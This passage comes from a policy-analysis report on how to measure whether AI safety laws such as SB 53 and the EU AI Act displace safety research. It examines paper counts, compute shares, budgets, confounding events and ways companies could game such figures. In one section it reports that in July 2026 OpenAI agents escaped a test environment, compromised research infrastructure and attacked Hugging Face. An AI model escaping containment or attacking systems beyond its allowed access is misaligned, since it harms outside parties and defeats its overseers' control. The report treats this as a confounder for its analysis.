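Secrecy affects safety work too. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, Google DeepMind had held back papers showing weaknesses in its own models or in OpenAI's. Finding weaknesses is a large part of safety research. Delaney and colleagues add that companies may withhold safety research because the results could help competitors or people trying to defeat a safeguard, and because writing a paper takes time. An evaluator who is busy with a required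 report might finish an experiment and never write it up. Publications would then fall even though the company had done the same research.

Legal caution could have a similar effect. Strauss and colleagues attribute companies' reluctance to share data about deployed systems partly to the risk of lawsuits. SB 53 may make companies more cautious, because a paper showing that a safeguard in a company's published framework doesn't work could draw the attorney general's attention. Lawyers might delay such a paper until engineers fix the problem. This effect is speculative, because the reported cases of companies withholding papers involve competition rather than safety laws.

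Companies also influence what outsiders publish about them. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worried about evaluators leaking trade secrets. Anthropic said that reviewers it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it keeps the right to sign off on reports by new firms. OpenAI said it usually removes secret details and lets reviewers disclose large cuts. A rise in evaluators' public reports could therefore come from looser contracts rather than more research.

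Even without secrecy, a law's effect takes a long time to appear in conference lists. A company might cancel a nine-month project in January 2026 to free staff for compliance work. The researchers would have finished in October 2026. After a six-month embargo, they could have submitted the paper to NeurIPS in May 2027 and presented it that December. The cancellation would first lower a conference count almost two years after the law took effect.

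Counting preprints gives earlier data than waiting for conference papers. *The Guardrail*, a website that collects new safety preprints every day and uses a language model to tag them, could supply monthly counts. An analyst using it should record when each paper first appeared, since a preprint and its conference version may come out in different years. The counts would still miss unpublished work, so companies could also disclose how many internal research reports their safety teams complete.

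### Whether system cards and risk reports count as research

Companies publish system cards with their models, and SB 53 now requires transparency reports. These documents can contain many pages of test results. If an analyst counts each one as a safety publication, a law that requires more reports will automatically appear to increase research.

For example, a company might publish 20 safety papers and 4 system cards in the year before a law, then 16 papers and 10 system cards or required reports in the year after. The combined total rises from 24 to 26, although the number of papers falls by a fifth. Faster model releases would also raise the total, regardless of how much safety research the company did.

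Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, and Delaney and colleagues counted only what companies had released as papers. These rules keep routine reporting out of the count, but they can also leave out research. A team that used to write a separate paper about each new evaluation might now describe each one in the system card instead. The paper count would then fall even though the team was still doing the same research.

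Coders can avoid both errors by applying the coding rule to each experiment rather than to the whole document. A system card may then contain compliance work, mixed work and research. Coders should count each new method once, on the date it first appears anywhere, so that a later paper about the same experiment doesn't add to the total.

A published framework rarely contains research, since it mostly describes what the company will do. A risk report may contain some. If the company's staff had to invent a way to estimate a risk, and they explain it well enough for others to repeat, that part meets the OECD's criteria for research even if the rest of the report is routine.

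### Better measures of research output

One improvement is to count papers in subfields that help least with compliance. A company that must assess and report catastrophic risks can use better dangerous-capability tests immediately, but has less immediate use for a theory of how rational agents behave. The table sorts some of the subfields in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* by their likely usefulness for meeting current duties, which is a matter of judgement.

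| Subfield | Papers, 2019–2026 | Likely use for compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Low |
| Scalable oversight, or supervising AI on work that people struggle to check | 164 | Low |
| Agent foundations, or the theory of goal-directed systems | 27 | Low |
| Red-teaming | 286 | High |
| Safeguards | 199 | High |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | High |

If regulation displaces research, the companies it binds should publish fewer papers than their earlier trend predicts in subfields that are of little use for compliance, even if they publish more on red-teaming. The sorting of subfields by their use for compliance will need revision as the rules change. Delaney and colleagues note that laws requiring explainable decisions could encourage work on how models reach their answers. Such laws would make interpretability more useful for compliance.

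The analysis should use numbers of papers rather than shares. Silva and Oduro found that work on interpreting and understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, as researchers turned to attacking and constraining language models. But the total number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282, so the number on interpreting and understanding models rose from 19 to about 417. Agent foundations fell from 18% of safety papers to less than 1%, but the number of papers rose from six to about eight.

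Another measure is papers per safety researcher, provided the analyst counts staff by the same rules every year. If a company grows from 50 safety researchers to 75 while its papers rise from 30 to 36, its output increases by a fifth, but papers per researcher fall from 0.60 to 0.48. Compliance work may be taking up researchers' time. New employees may also not have finished a paper yet, so it helps to repeat the calculation with the previous year's staff. Harder projects and stricter vetting would lower the ratio too.

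Citations by outsiders can show whether the research was useful to anyone else. Citation totals are unreliable for this because a few papers dominate them. Strauss and colleagues count 17,709 citations for all of OpenAI's generative AI research, but say their data seem to omit one OpenAI paper's roughly 13,000 citations, which would raise the total by almost three-quarters.

A better version would count only citations from outside the company during each paper's first twelve months, and compare the company's typical paper with other safety papers of the same age. The comparison is needed because citations rise as a field grows and produces more papers that can cite earlier ones.

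Reuse is harder to count but is better evidence of whether a result works. In Xu's report, Avijit Ghosh of the AI platform Hugging Face argues that it matters little whether companies publish in journals or on blogs, as long as they release enough code, data or model weights for others to check and extend the work. An analyst could count how many outside teams run a company's evaluation or build on its tools. This would also help with assessing system cards, because if other researchers adopt a test that first appeared in one, the company produced more than paperwork.

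## Measuring safety budgets and compute

A company that cuts its safety researchers' budget or computing power usually does so long before it publishes fewer safety papers. Budgets and compute records could therefore show displacement earlier than publications can, and they also cover work the company keeps secret. Outsiders have very little of this information, although a few numbers came out in 2026.

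### What companies disclose

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. The most relevant number is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

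That week came more than six months after SB 53 took effect, so it can't show what changed when the law arrived. A single week is also short enough that large training runs can change the safety share. Suppose a company's safety work uses 60 units of compute every week, while the rest of its R&D uses between 700 and 1,200 units, depending on training runs. The safety share then varies between 7.9% and 4.8%.

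Like a share of staff or job openings, the percentage of R&D compute used for safety can fall while the amount grows. If R&D compute grows from 1,000 units to 3,000 and the safety share falls from 6% to 4%, safety compute doubles from 60 units to 120. A company that doesn't want to reveal how many chips it has could publish an index instead, with its safety compute in July 2026 set at 100. In this example, the index would rise to 200.

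Safety spending in dollars is harder to find. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned share offering, describes the company as a public benefit corporation that must balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI. That duty leaves the amount of safety spending to the company's judgement. The blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists ten main points from the filing, including $131 billion of cash on hand and roughly $800 billion of compute commitments, but none gives a figure for safety spending. American companies normally report research and development as a single total, which doesn't separate spending on interpretability from spending on faster models.

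Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. Investors may dislike these costs, while regulators and recruits may welcome them, so a company has reason to describe the same budget differently to each audience. An analyst should prefer figures that someone outside the company has checked.

Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor measures such as its compute allocation. An earlier review suggests that the public may see only part of what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's evaluators could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping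 other developers. Compute records are sensitive for the same reason, so an evaluator might be allowed to confirm the 6% figure but not to publish the data behind it.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

The best-documented promise of safety compute came before the laws. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. It called the team its chief bet in basic research but expected many other teams to contribute.

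OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later. Half a dozen people familiar with its work said it had never received anything close to the promised amount (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and teams could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between. Executives routinely turned down the team's requests. Five of the sources said access got worse after the board tried and failed to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, while another said the shortage had existed from the start.

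In passages from a later New Yorker investigation, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on or closely with the team estimated that it received only 1–2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, replied that the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed that OpenAI reserved better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes.

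In 2024, OpenAI told US senators that its compute pledge had always covered safety efforts across the company and that it was still upholding the pledge. The original announcement partly supports this, since it mentions contributions from many teams. But in that announcement OpenAI dedicated the compute to aligning superintelligence, a much narrower subject than AI safety, so work on the safety of ChatGPT would not obviously count.

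Outsiders couldn't settle the disagreement because OpenAI had not published how much compute it had secured, which projects counted or when they would receive their share. Kahn reports that even the team never learned whether to expect an equal amount each year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The four years end in July 2027, so under the second schedule the deadline hasn't passed.

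The pledge is also much smaller than it sounds because it counts only compute "secured to date". Suppose a company has secured 100 units of compute and promises 20 of them to safety, in four yearly instalments of 5, and its total use triples every year, from 50 units to 150, 450 and 1,350. The promised compute is 10% of the company's use in the first year and less than 0.4% in the fourth. Over all four years, it is 20 units out of 2,000, or 1%.

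A report that safety got 1–2% of the company's compute therefore doesn't by itself prove that OpenAI broke its promise. Kahn's sources gave stronger evidence because they compared the team's allocation with the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which was the quantity the promise was based on.

For a study of regulation, this episode mainly shows the danger of choosing the wrong baseline. The researchers were already short of compute in 2023 and early 2024, when neither California nor the EU required OpenAI to do any safety work. An analyst who took 20% as the level before the laws would find an enormous decline by 2026 and might wrongly blame SB 53 for it. Nor does comparing the 1–2% with Anthropic's 6% show that safety compute grew, because the 1–2% is one team's share of all compute at OpenAI, while the 6% is all safety work's share of R&D compute at Anthropic.

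The LessWrong contributor ptd (2026) proposes, in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, that companies commit a quarter of their compute to safety once models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% figure is based on nuclear plants, where safety often makes up 20–30% of capital costs. But a nuclear plant's safety budget pays largely for equipment and procedures, and an AI company could likewise meet the compute target by running more monitors, without doing any additional research.

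### What counts as safety compute

A useful pledge or disclosure has to define both the safety work and the total. Four kinds of work could count as safety compute:

- experiments, in which researchers train or examine models to learn something new about safety
- evaluations, which test a particular model for dangerous capabilities
- monitoring, in which other AI systems watch for misuse or misbehaviour
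- safety training, which teaches a particular model to refuse harmful requests or follow its developer's rules

The total could be all of the company's compute, including what it uses to serve customers, or only the part used for R&D. The next table shows an imaginary company that uses 1,000 units of compute, including 600 for R&D, which covers all its safety work.

| Work counted as safety | Units | Share of all compute | Share of R&D compute |
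|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 12 | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Experiments and evaluations | 18 | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Experiments, evaluations and monitoring | 42 | 4.2% | 7.0% |
| All four | 60 | 6.0% | 10.0% |

The company could truthfully announce any share from 1.2% to 10%. Of the four categories, experiments are the closest to safety research, while legally required evaluations are either mixed or compliance work.

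The broadest definition can also hide displacement. If the company doubles its monitoring from 24 units to 48 and halves its experiments from 12 to 6, its safety compute rises from 60 units to 78. Safety's share of R&D compute rises from 10% to 13%, even though new research gets half as much compute as before.

Monitoring can easily become the largest item. OpenAI said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring added about 20% compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If monitors added 20% to half of the imaginary company's R&D compute, they would use 60 units, as much as all four kinds of safety work in the table combined. A study of displacement should count developing a better monitor as research, but record running it on every job separately, unless a law or the company's own framework requires that monitoring, which would make it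 compliance work.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) has the most detailed scheme for publishing such figures. Each company would log the owner, chip type and purpose of every job, then publish how it divided its compute, perhaps every two weeks. Logging the chip type addresses the complaint about OpenAI's oldest cluster, because hours can then be adjusted for the speed of the chip. If an old chip does a third of the work of a new one, 300 hours on old chips should count as 100 on new ones.

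In an illustrative disclosure, 64% of compute goes to capabilities R&D, 4% to other R&D and 4% to classifiers that check for misuse. Most of the rest serves customers or sits idle. Other R&D therefore makes up 5.9% of all R&D compute, close to Anthropic's estimate of 6%. If Anthropic divided its compute similarly, that 6% would be about 4% of its total compute.

Dean and Larsen designed their categories to verify a slowdown in AI development, so they count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. This suits their purpose, but it would exclude some safety research, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably, which can make it both safer and more useful. Their "other R&D" category could also include required tests, so a new law might enlarge it without adding any research.

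One of their smaller suggestions would help with this. Each disclosure would describe about 30 projects outside capabilities R&D. The company would choose them at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute. Coders could then sort them into research, compliance work and mixed work. With 30 projects, an estimate that half the compute goes to research would have a 95% margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Combining a year's 26 disclosures would reduce it to about 3.5 points, if the draws were independent.

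Auditing might not be precise enough to detect displacement. Dean and Larsen argue that strong audits could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error is larger than the 4% used for R&D outside capabilities. Such an audit could confirm that capabilities R&D had fallen from 66% of compute to 20%, the kind of change they have in mind, but it could fail to detect that a company had stopped doing safety research altogether.

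They recommend that companies start by putting the disclosures into their SB 53 frameworks. Since California can fine large developers for not following those frameworks, companies would have a reason to report accurate figures. The disclosures would then provide some of the data needed to measure the law's effect.

It also matters where the compute for new safety work comes from. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a company that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. If customers would gain a lot from the finished frontier models, delaying those models would do more harm than serving customers less now, so the extra safety compute should come from customers. If they would gain less, the company should cut capability research as well. In one baseline simulation, taking compute from customers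 early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%.

Those probabilities depend on the model's assumptions, and none of its three uses of compute is specifically for compliance work. But a developer faces the same choice when a law requires more testing. If the tests run on chips that would otherwise have served customers, safety researchers lose no compute. A compute record that covers only the safety department wouldn't show which other department had given up the chips.

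### Grants to outside researchers

Some companies and their affiliates also pay for safety research elsewhere. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in its 2026 survey response that its affiliated non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, had made an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and AI resilience. In March 2026 the foundation promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year. The AI resilience part includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research.

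The foundation's commitment is far larger than most figures in this field, but it is not a safety research budget. An unknown part of it will go to health, and some of the rest may go to standards and routine tests. OpenAI also described the commitment as part of its recent corporate restructuring, and that restructuring is a more obvious cause than SB 53.

Grants like these can rise while a company's own research shrinks. Suppose a developer cuts its internal safety research from $200 million to $150 million in the year after a law passes, while an affiliated foundation starts giving $100 million to universities. Total funding rises by a quarter even though internal research falls by a quarter. The total is the right figure for judging whether the world has more safety research, but the internal figure is better for judging whether compliance work displaced research at the developer, because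 outside researchers usually can't study the company's unreleased models.

Staff moves between a company and its foundation can distort counts of safety researchers at both. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder, moved to the OpenAI Foundation to lead its work on AI resilience. If a safety researcher makes the same move and continues the same project, the company's count falls by one, but the total amount of safety research stays the same.

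Measures of safety funding should list compute separately from money. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* describes a five-year pledge of computing capacity worth about $50 million a year on average, which a university can't use to hire anyone. How much compute a dollar figure represents also depends on the price per chip-hour. At $2 an hour, $50 million represents 25 million chip-hours, and at $4 it represents 12.5 million. Donors should therefore state the number of hours and the type of chip as well as the dollar value.

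### What compliance costs

To estimate displacement, an analyst also has to know what the law costs. The figure at the centre of the exchange between Scott Alexander and Rohit Krishnan was 1–2% of training costs. As Krishnan explains in Strange Loop Canon, it starts from findings by METR and Apollo, another organisation that evaluates models, which put internal testing at around $25 million. Alexander compared this with $25 billion for training runs:

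$25 million / $25 billion = 0.1%

The direct cost is therefore 5–10% of the figure used in the debate. The rest, at least 90%, is an allowance for friction, which is an informed guess rather than the measured price of a test.

The percentage also depends heavily on the denominator. The same $25 million would be 5% of revenue for a developer that has just passed SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, though a smaller company might test less. It would be 25% of a $100 million safety research budget.

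The 0.1% and 1–2% figures concern the cost of testing itself. They don't measure the effect of SB 53 or the EU Code, because the leading developers were testing their models before any law required it. To estimate what a particular law adds, researchers should list the tasks it requires, price the staff, compute and outside help each task needs, and subtract what the company would have spent anyway.

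Suppose the work a law requires costs a company $30 million: 30 full-time staff at $600,000 each, $7 million of compute, and $5 million for lawyers and external evaluators. If the company would have spent $20 million on the same tests and documents without the law, the law added $10 million. Using the total instead would triple the law's apparent cost and make the displacement ratio look smaller than it is.

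Some effects of regulation, including the friction that worries Krishnan, never appear in a compliance budget. If 200 safety researchers each spend one hour of a 40-hour week waiting for approvals or answering lawyers' questions, the company loses the equivalent of five full-time researchers. This loss involves no new hires or invoices, so only a time-use survey would reveal it.

### Why a bigger budget may not buy more research

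Even an accurate research budget doesn't show how much research was done. If safety laws make evaluators scarcer, part of the money will go to higher pay, as Goolsbee found with US government R&D spending.

An analyst can correct for this by dividing each part of the budget by its own price index. In the following example, pay for the same job rises by 40% and the price of compute falls by 20%. The last column shows spending on pay divided by 1.4 and spending on compute divided by 0.8.

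| | Before the law | After the law | After the law, at the earlier prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $60 million | $84 million | $60 million |
| Compute | $40 million | $44 million | $55 million |
| Total | $100 million | $128 million | $115 million |

The budget rises by 28%, but the resources it buys rise by only 15%, and all of that increase is compute. The company employs 100 researchers in both years, at $600,000 each before the law and $840,000 each after it. It could truthfully announce record safety spending even though its research team had not grown.

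Higher pay can also displace research at a company that moves nobody to compliance work. If the pay budget had stayed at $60 million, the company could have afforded only 71 researchers at the new rate. But an analyst can attribute that loss to the law only to the extent that the law raised pay. Competition for capabilities researchers could easily have raised pay more than the law did.

The pay index has to follow the same job over time. Average pay is unsuitable because it also rises when a company replaces junior researchers with senior ones, and then the extra money may well buy better research. Analysts could use job advertisements that state salary ranges to compare similar posts in different years, but the advertisements usually leave out shares, which can be a large part of pay at AI companies.

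Changes in share prices can distort the accounts in other ways. Mowshowitz explains that an $80 billion loss in Anthropic's filing came from revaluing notes as the company's stock rose, although its operations brought in cash. If a safety team's budget includes shares at their current value, a rising share price could make the budget grow even if the team adds no researchers or experiments. Analysts should ask for separate figures for cash and share pay, and for the number of full-time-equivalent staff they cover.

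## Other changes that move the same measures

In 2026, the year SB 53 took effect, AI companies also grew quickly, dealt with a serious security incident and handed much of their research to AI agents. Each of these changes can raise or lower the staff counts, paper counts and budgets that a law might affect. But each also leaves evidence that a law would not, so an analyst can often tell its effects from the law's.

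### Company growth

OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report described in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026). Most of the new employees would work in product development, engineering, research and sales.

OpenAI would have to add about 155 people to the roughly 200 safety staff that Olson counted to keep their share of the workforce steady as the company grows. Growth also increases job openings and compute. It increases compliance headcounts too if the analyst counts by job title, because a bigger company needs more lawyers for contracts, tax and employment.

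Company growth should enlarge most research teams, while a safety law should mainly affect safety teams, so the analyst can compare teams within one company. If other research staff grew by 60% and safety research staff by 35%, growth alone would not explain the difference. A change in the company's priorities still might, so the analyst also needs to know whether safety researchers moved to compliance work.

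Companies also grow by buying other companies. In March 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, a start-up with tools for testing and securing AI agents. A purchase like this can add a team of testers in one day without any job advertisements. When staff numbers jump but job openings do not, the analyst should check for an acquisition, which does not increase the number of safety staff worldwide.

### The July 2026 break-in

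In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The dates of what followed come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), except for the start of EU enforcement:

- 20 July: OpenAI, having discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, shuts down the container service it uses for training. It later restores the service with many more restrictions.
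- 2 August: The European Commission gains the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.
- 7 August: OpenAI finds preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, may have critical hacking abilities, and restricts work on it further.
- 18 August: OpenAI announces that it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run is still on hold.

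A before-and-after test centred on 2 August would compare OpenAI before and during the crisis. The company said it made the changes because of the break-in and Astra's abilities, and did not mention any law. Researchers who ignored this could attribute a lot of new safety work to EU enforcement.

An incident like this should raise spending on monitoring, security and alignment, and lower spending on the paused training. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the compute used by Astra-class training experiments went to testing safety and security fixes, though much of that was probably routine testing rather than research. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work into its new secure environments first, while many other jobs waited. That would raise safety's share of compute even if OpenAI ran no additional experiments.

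Total compute can hold steady even under new restrictions. In the week after 7 August, compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while compute for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers had found other uses for the compute, and they might do the same if a law slowed one kind of work. A fall in that work would therefore not prove that the company was doing less research overall.

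Daily compute records could help distinguish the effects of the break-in from those of the law, because a change that began on 20 July would have come almost two weeks before enforcement. Staff counts and papers change far too slowly to show a gap that short. The kind of safety work that grew could also help distinguish them. The break-in gave OpenAI a reason to improve containment and monitoring, but no new reason to test whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. If biological testing also grew in August, EU enforcement would be a more plausible cause.

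OpenAI can also be compared with Anthropic, which became subject to the same EU rules on the same day. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. If safety compute rose by 30% at OpenAI and 4% at Anthropic over the same months, EU enforcement would probably explain little of OpenAI's increase.

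But the incident affected Anthropic too. House Democrats wrote to both companies demanding answers about rogue agents, and both companies signed a letter about pacing AI development. The incident may also have made stricter laws more likely, in which case some of the later safety work was done in anticipation of those laws.

California said the break-in did not meet the threshold for reporting an incident under SB 53, its AI safety law, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, so the reporting duty does not explain OpenAI's response. But the law may still have contributed. It also lets the state fine large developers for breaking their own published frameworks, and OpenAI restricted Astra because of a threshold in its Preparedness Framework.

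In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU Code. It described the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law. Whether SB 53 required the restrictions on Astra depends on which of those practices OpenAI carried over into the newer document. If SB 53 did require them, the jump in Astra's abilities triggered the work and the law made it risky to skip. Both would then have been necessary, so it would make little sense to attribute the work to only one of them.

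The crisis also led to plans for more paperwork. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Such documents resemble compliance work even if no law requires them. If OpenAI later adds this rule to a framework it must follow under SB 53, compliance work will seem to jump even though nobody's job has changed, unless coders also apply the new list of duties to earlier months.

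The cleanest data on SB 53 cover January to June 2026, before the crisis. Six months is long enough to see changes in job openings and perhaps in how people spend their time, but not in papers. EU enforcement has no comparable period at OpenAI, so any estimate of enforcement's effect should be calculated both with and without that company.

### Automated research

A count of people now leaves out a large and fast-growing part of what goes into research, the use of AI agents. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The figure had been over $600 in mid-August and, according to the investor Tunguz, $14 in late March. Over 250 working days, the October figure comes to $600,000, the same as a researcher's yearly pay in the budget examples above, though OpenAI's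 own cost is probably lower.

A survey of 101 people at OpenAI gives a rough idea of how far headcount can understate the research done by teams that use AI agents. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken literally, this means 60 researchers with agents are worth 100 without them. A team that shrank from 100 people to 75 but gained agents could then do as much as 125 people did before, although judging by headcount, it would seem to have lost a quarter of its research.

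This is an opinion about a hypothetical trade, from people whose employer sells agents. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's interviewees also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". The figures cover OpenAI's whole research organisation, so safety teams may gain more or less from agents than other teams do.

Automation should reduce research openings, and eventually research staff, while increasing compute use and the number of experiments. Crowding out would also reduce openings and staff, but it would not produce more safety experiments. If a company has fewer safety researchers but runs more safety experiments, automation is the better explanation. Hiring on other research teams is also useful evidence, because automation should reduce it too.

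Papers are a less reliable sign, because agents can write them faster than people can check them. OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts after finding a sign error, and revised fourteen others. If safety teams begin publishing this way, an analyst should wait several months before counting a paper and leave out any that the company has withdrawn.

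Records of what agents do could become a better measure than headcounts. OpenAI already sorts its agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. If it also labelled the output as research, compliance work or mixed, the records would show how much agent time goes into required filings, without relying on people to remember how they had spent their week.

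In the same data, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output, and people still set the research priorities. In October the agents did 5.7 eight-hour workdays of activity per researcher each day. When a senior researcher spends a day on a legal filing, several agents may now have nobody to direct them or check their work. Compliance work could therefore displace more research than it did in 2024, even if it takes no more of people's time.

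### Automated compliance

Agents can also do compliance work. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, explains how this could lower the cost of regulation and lists many tasks that future agents could perform, including evaluating models, monitoring for incidents, filing transparency reports, training employees and corresponding with regulators. Other duties would stay expensive. An agent can't physically guard a data centre, and some tests need people to try to mislead a model. Automation also can't shorten a mandatory six-month wait before a developer may distribute its model's weights.

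As agents take over automatable tasks, the number of compliance staff should fall even if the law stays the same. This can distort the displacement ratio. For example, a law might add 30 FTEs of compliance work and leave research 10 FTEs below its counterfactual, a ratio of 0.33. If agents later do two-thirds of the compliance work, the ratio rises to 1, and the law appears three times as harmful even though research is still 10 FTEs short.

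If AI agents take over writing the reports, evaluators can return to their experiments, and the loss of safety research might well shrink. Displacement measured in 2026 could therefore be temporary. But the agents also need compute, and if it comes from the safety team's allocation, the law may divert compute from experiments instead of evaluators' time.

To detect automated compliance, an analyst can track how many hours of human work each required report takes. If the hours fall while the reports stay equally detailed, automation has probably replaced some of the human work. If the reports also get shorter and repeat more text from earlier reports, the company may be making less effort.

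The same paper proposes "automatability triggers", under which a regulation would take effect only once AI had made compliance cheap enough. This could reduce the burden on developers, but it would make the law's effect harder to measure. The law would begin just as agents were changing how the same companies did both research and compliance, so a before-and-after comparison would mix the effects of the law with those of the agents.

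### Closed teams, stock listings and other company decisions

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the leaders for each subject reported to its head of safety. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), nobody appeared to have lost a job.

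Counting team names could show the loss of a whole safety team here, while counting people might show no change. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that earlier in the year OpenAI had closed a team that promoted its official mission and transferred all seven employees elsewhere. In both cases, an analyst has to find out what the people did next. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness, stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI, which may still be safety research.

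Researchers' next jobs can also help identify the cause. They are likely to move into writing frameworks, running required tests or answering regulators if a law is displacing research, and into product work if commercial pressure is responsible. OpenAI described its reorganisation as streamlining before a stock market listing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, and the company also closed Sora, its video app. A safety law would not explain Sora's closure, so commercial pressure is a better explanation for the closure and the reorganisation together.

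Departures are harder to interpret because people leave for many reasons. OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July, when the company put safety back under its research division. If many safety researchers left soon after a law took effect, exit interviews could show whether they left because of paperwork. Without interviews, their next jobs are some evidence, since someone who leaves to escape paperwork would probably not join another large developer with the same duties.

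A stock market listing can raise the compliance headcount too, because a public company needs lawyers and accountants for its financial filings. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for listings in 2026. A search for "compliance" in job titles would wrongly count many of these jobs.

Lawsuits can enlarge the legal department and make companies more cautious about publishing. Any research they prompt should concern the subject of the case. If parents sue over a chatbot's effect on their child, the company has reason to study how its models talk to children, but little reason to design a better biological-weapons test. A law such as SB 53, which concerns catastrophic risks, would be more likely to prompt work on the weapons test than on conversations with children.

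Corporate customers can demand safety work as well. Before buying an agent, a bank may ask the developer for evidence that it won't leak client data. Such requests should increase testing at any developer that sells to banks, including one too small for the American laws to cover. They should have little effect on a large developer that sells mainly to consumers. The analyst can also check who receives the results, since a test report prepared for one customer probably wasn't prompted by a law.

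### More researchers and more donations

Safety research can also grow because more people are able to do it. Fellowships such as MATS train newcomers, and donors pay for many of the places. Graduates can work for developers covered by the laws or for others, so both groups should gain safety staff and, after a delay, publish more papers.

Pay can help distinguish a larger supply of researchers from stronger demand for them. If a law makes companies compete for evaluators, both the number of evaluators and their pay should rise. If the field is training more evaluators, the number should rise while pay stays flat or falls. Since all AI pay has been changing quickly, the comparison should be with similar jobs outside safety:

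| Evaluators employed | Evaluators' pay relative to similar AI jobs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More | Higher | Stronger demand, perhaps because of a law |
| More | Lower | More trained people |
| Fewer | Higher | Fewer trained people available |
| Fewer | Lower | Weaker demand, perhaps because of automation |

Real data will be less clear, because supply and demand can change together. A law that creates steady jobs for evaluators may persuade more students to train. Part of the extra supply would then be an effect of the law, delayed by several years. Pay also can't show whether the evaluators are doing research or routine tests.

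Donations can also draw researchers out of companies, for example when a foundation funds a new institute that hires them. An analyst can avoid mistaking this for displacement by checking whether the same people now work on similar problems at the institute.

### Gaming the measures

Once regulators, journalists or investors use a number to judge a company, the company has a reason to improve that number as cheaply as possible. The direction depends on what the company wants. One that endorsed a law may want to show that its research has flourished, while one that is lobbying for repeal may want the law to look expensive. Besides relabelling its staff, a company could use any of these methods:

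| Measure | Cheap way to change it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | Take on temporary fellows just before the annual count | Average the FTEs over the whole year |
| Research openings | Advertise posts that the company doesn't intend to fill | Look for matching new employees six months later |
| Safety papers | Divide one project into three papers | Count distinct experiments and methods |
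| Safety compute | Rerun old evaluations on idle chips during the week of the disclosure | Have an outsider choose the week afterwards, at random |
| Safety budget | Charge the safety team a larger share of the rent | Count only direct spending, such as pay and compute |
| Time spent on research | Ask staff to record meetings about required reports as research | Compare a random sample of answers with calendars |
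| Compliance costs | Charge ordinary product tests to the law | Compare the cost of the same report at several companies |

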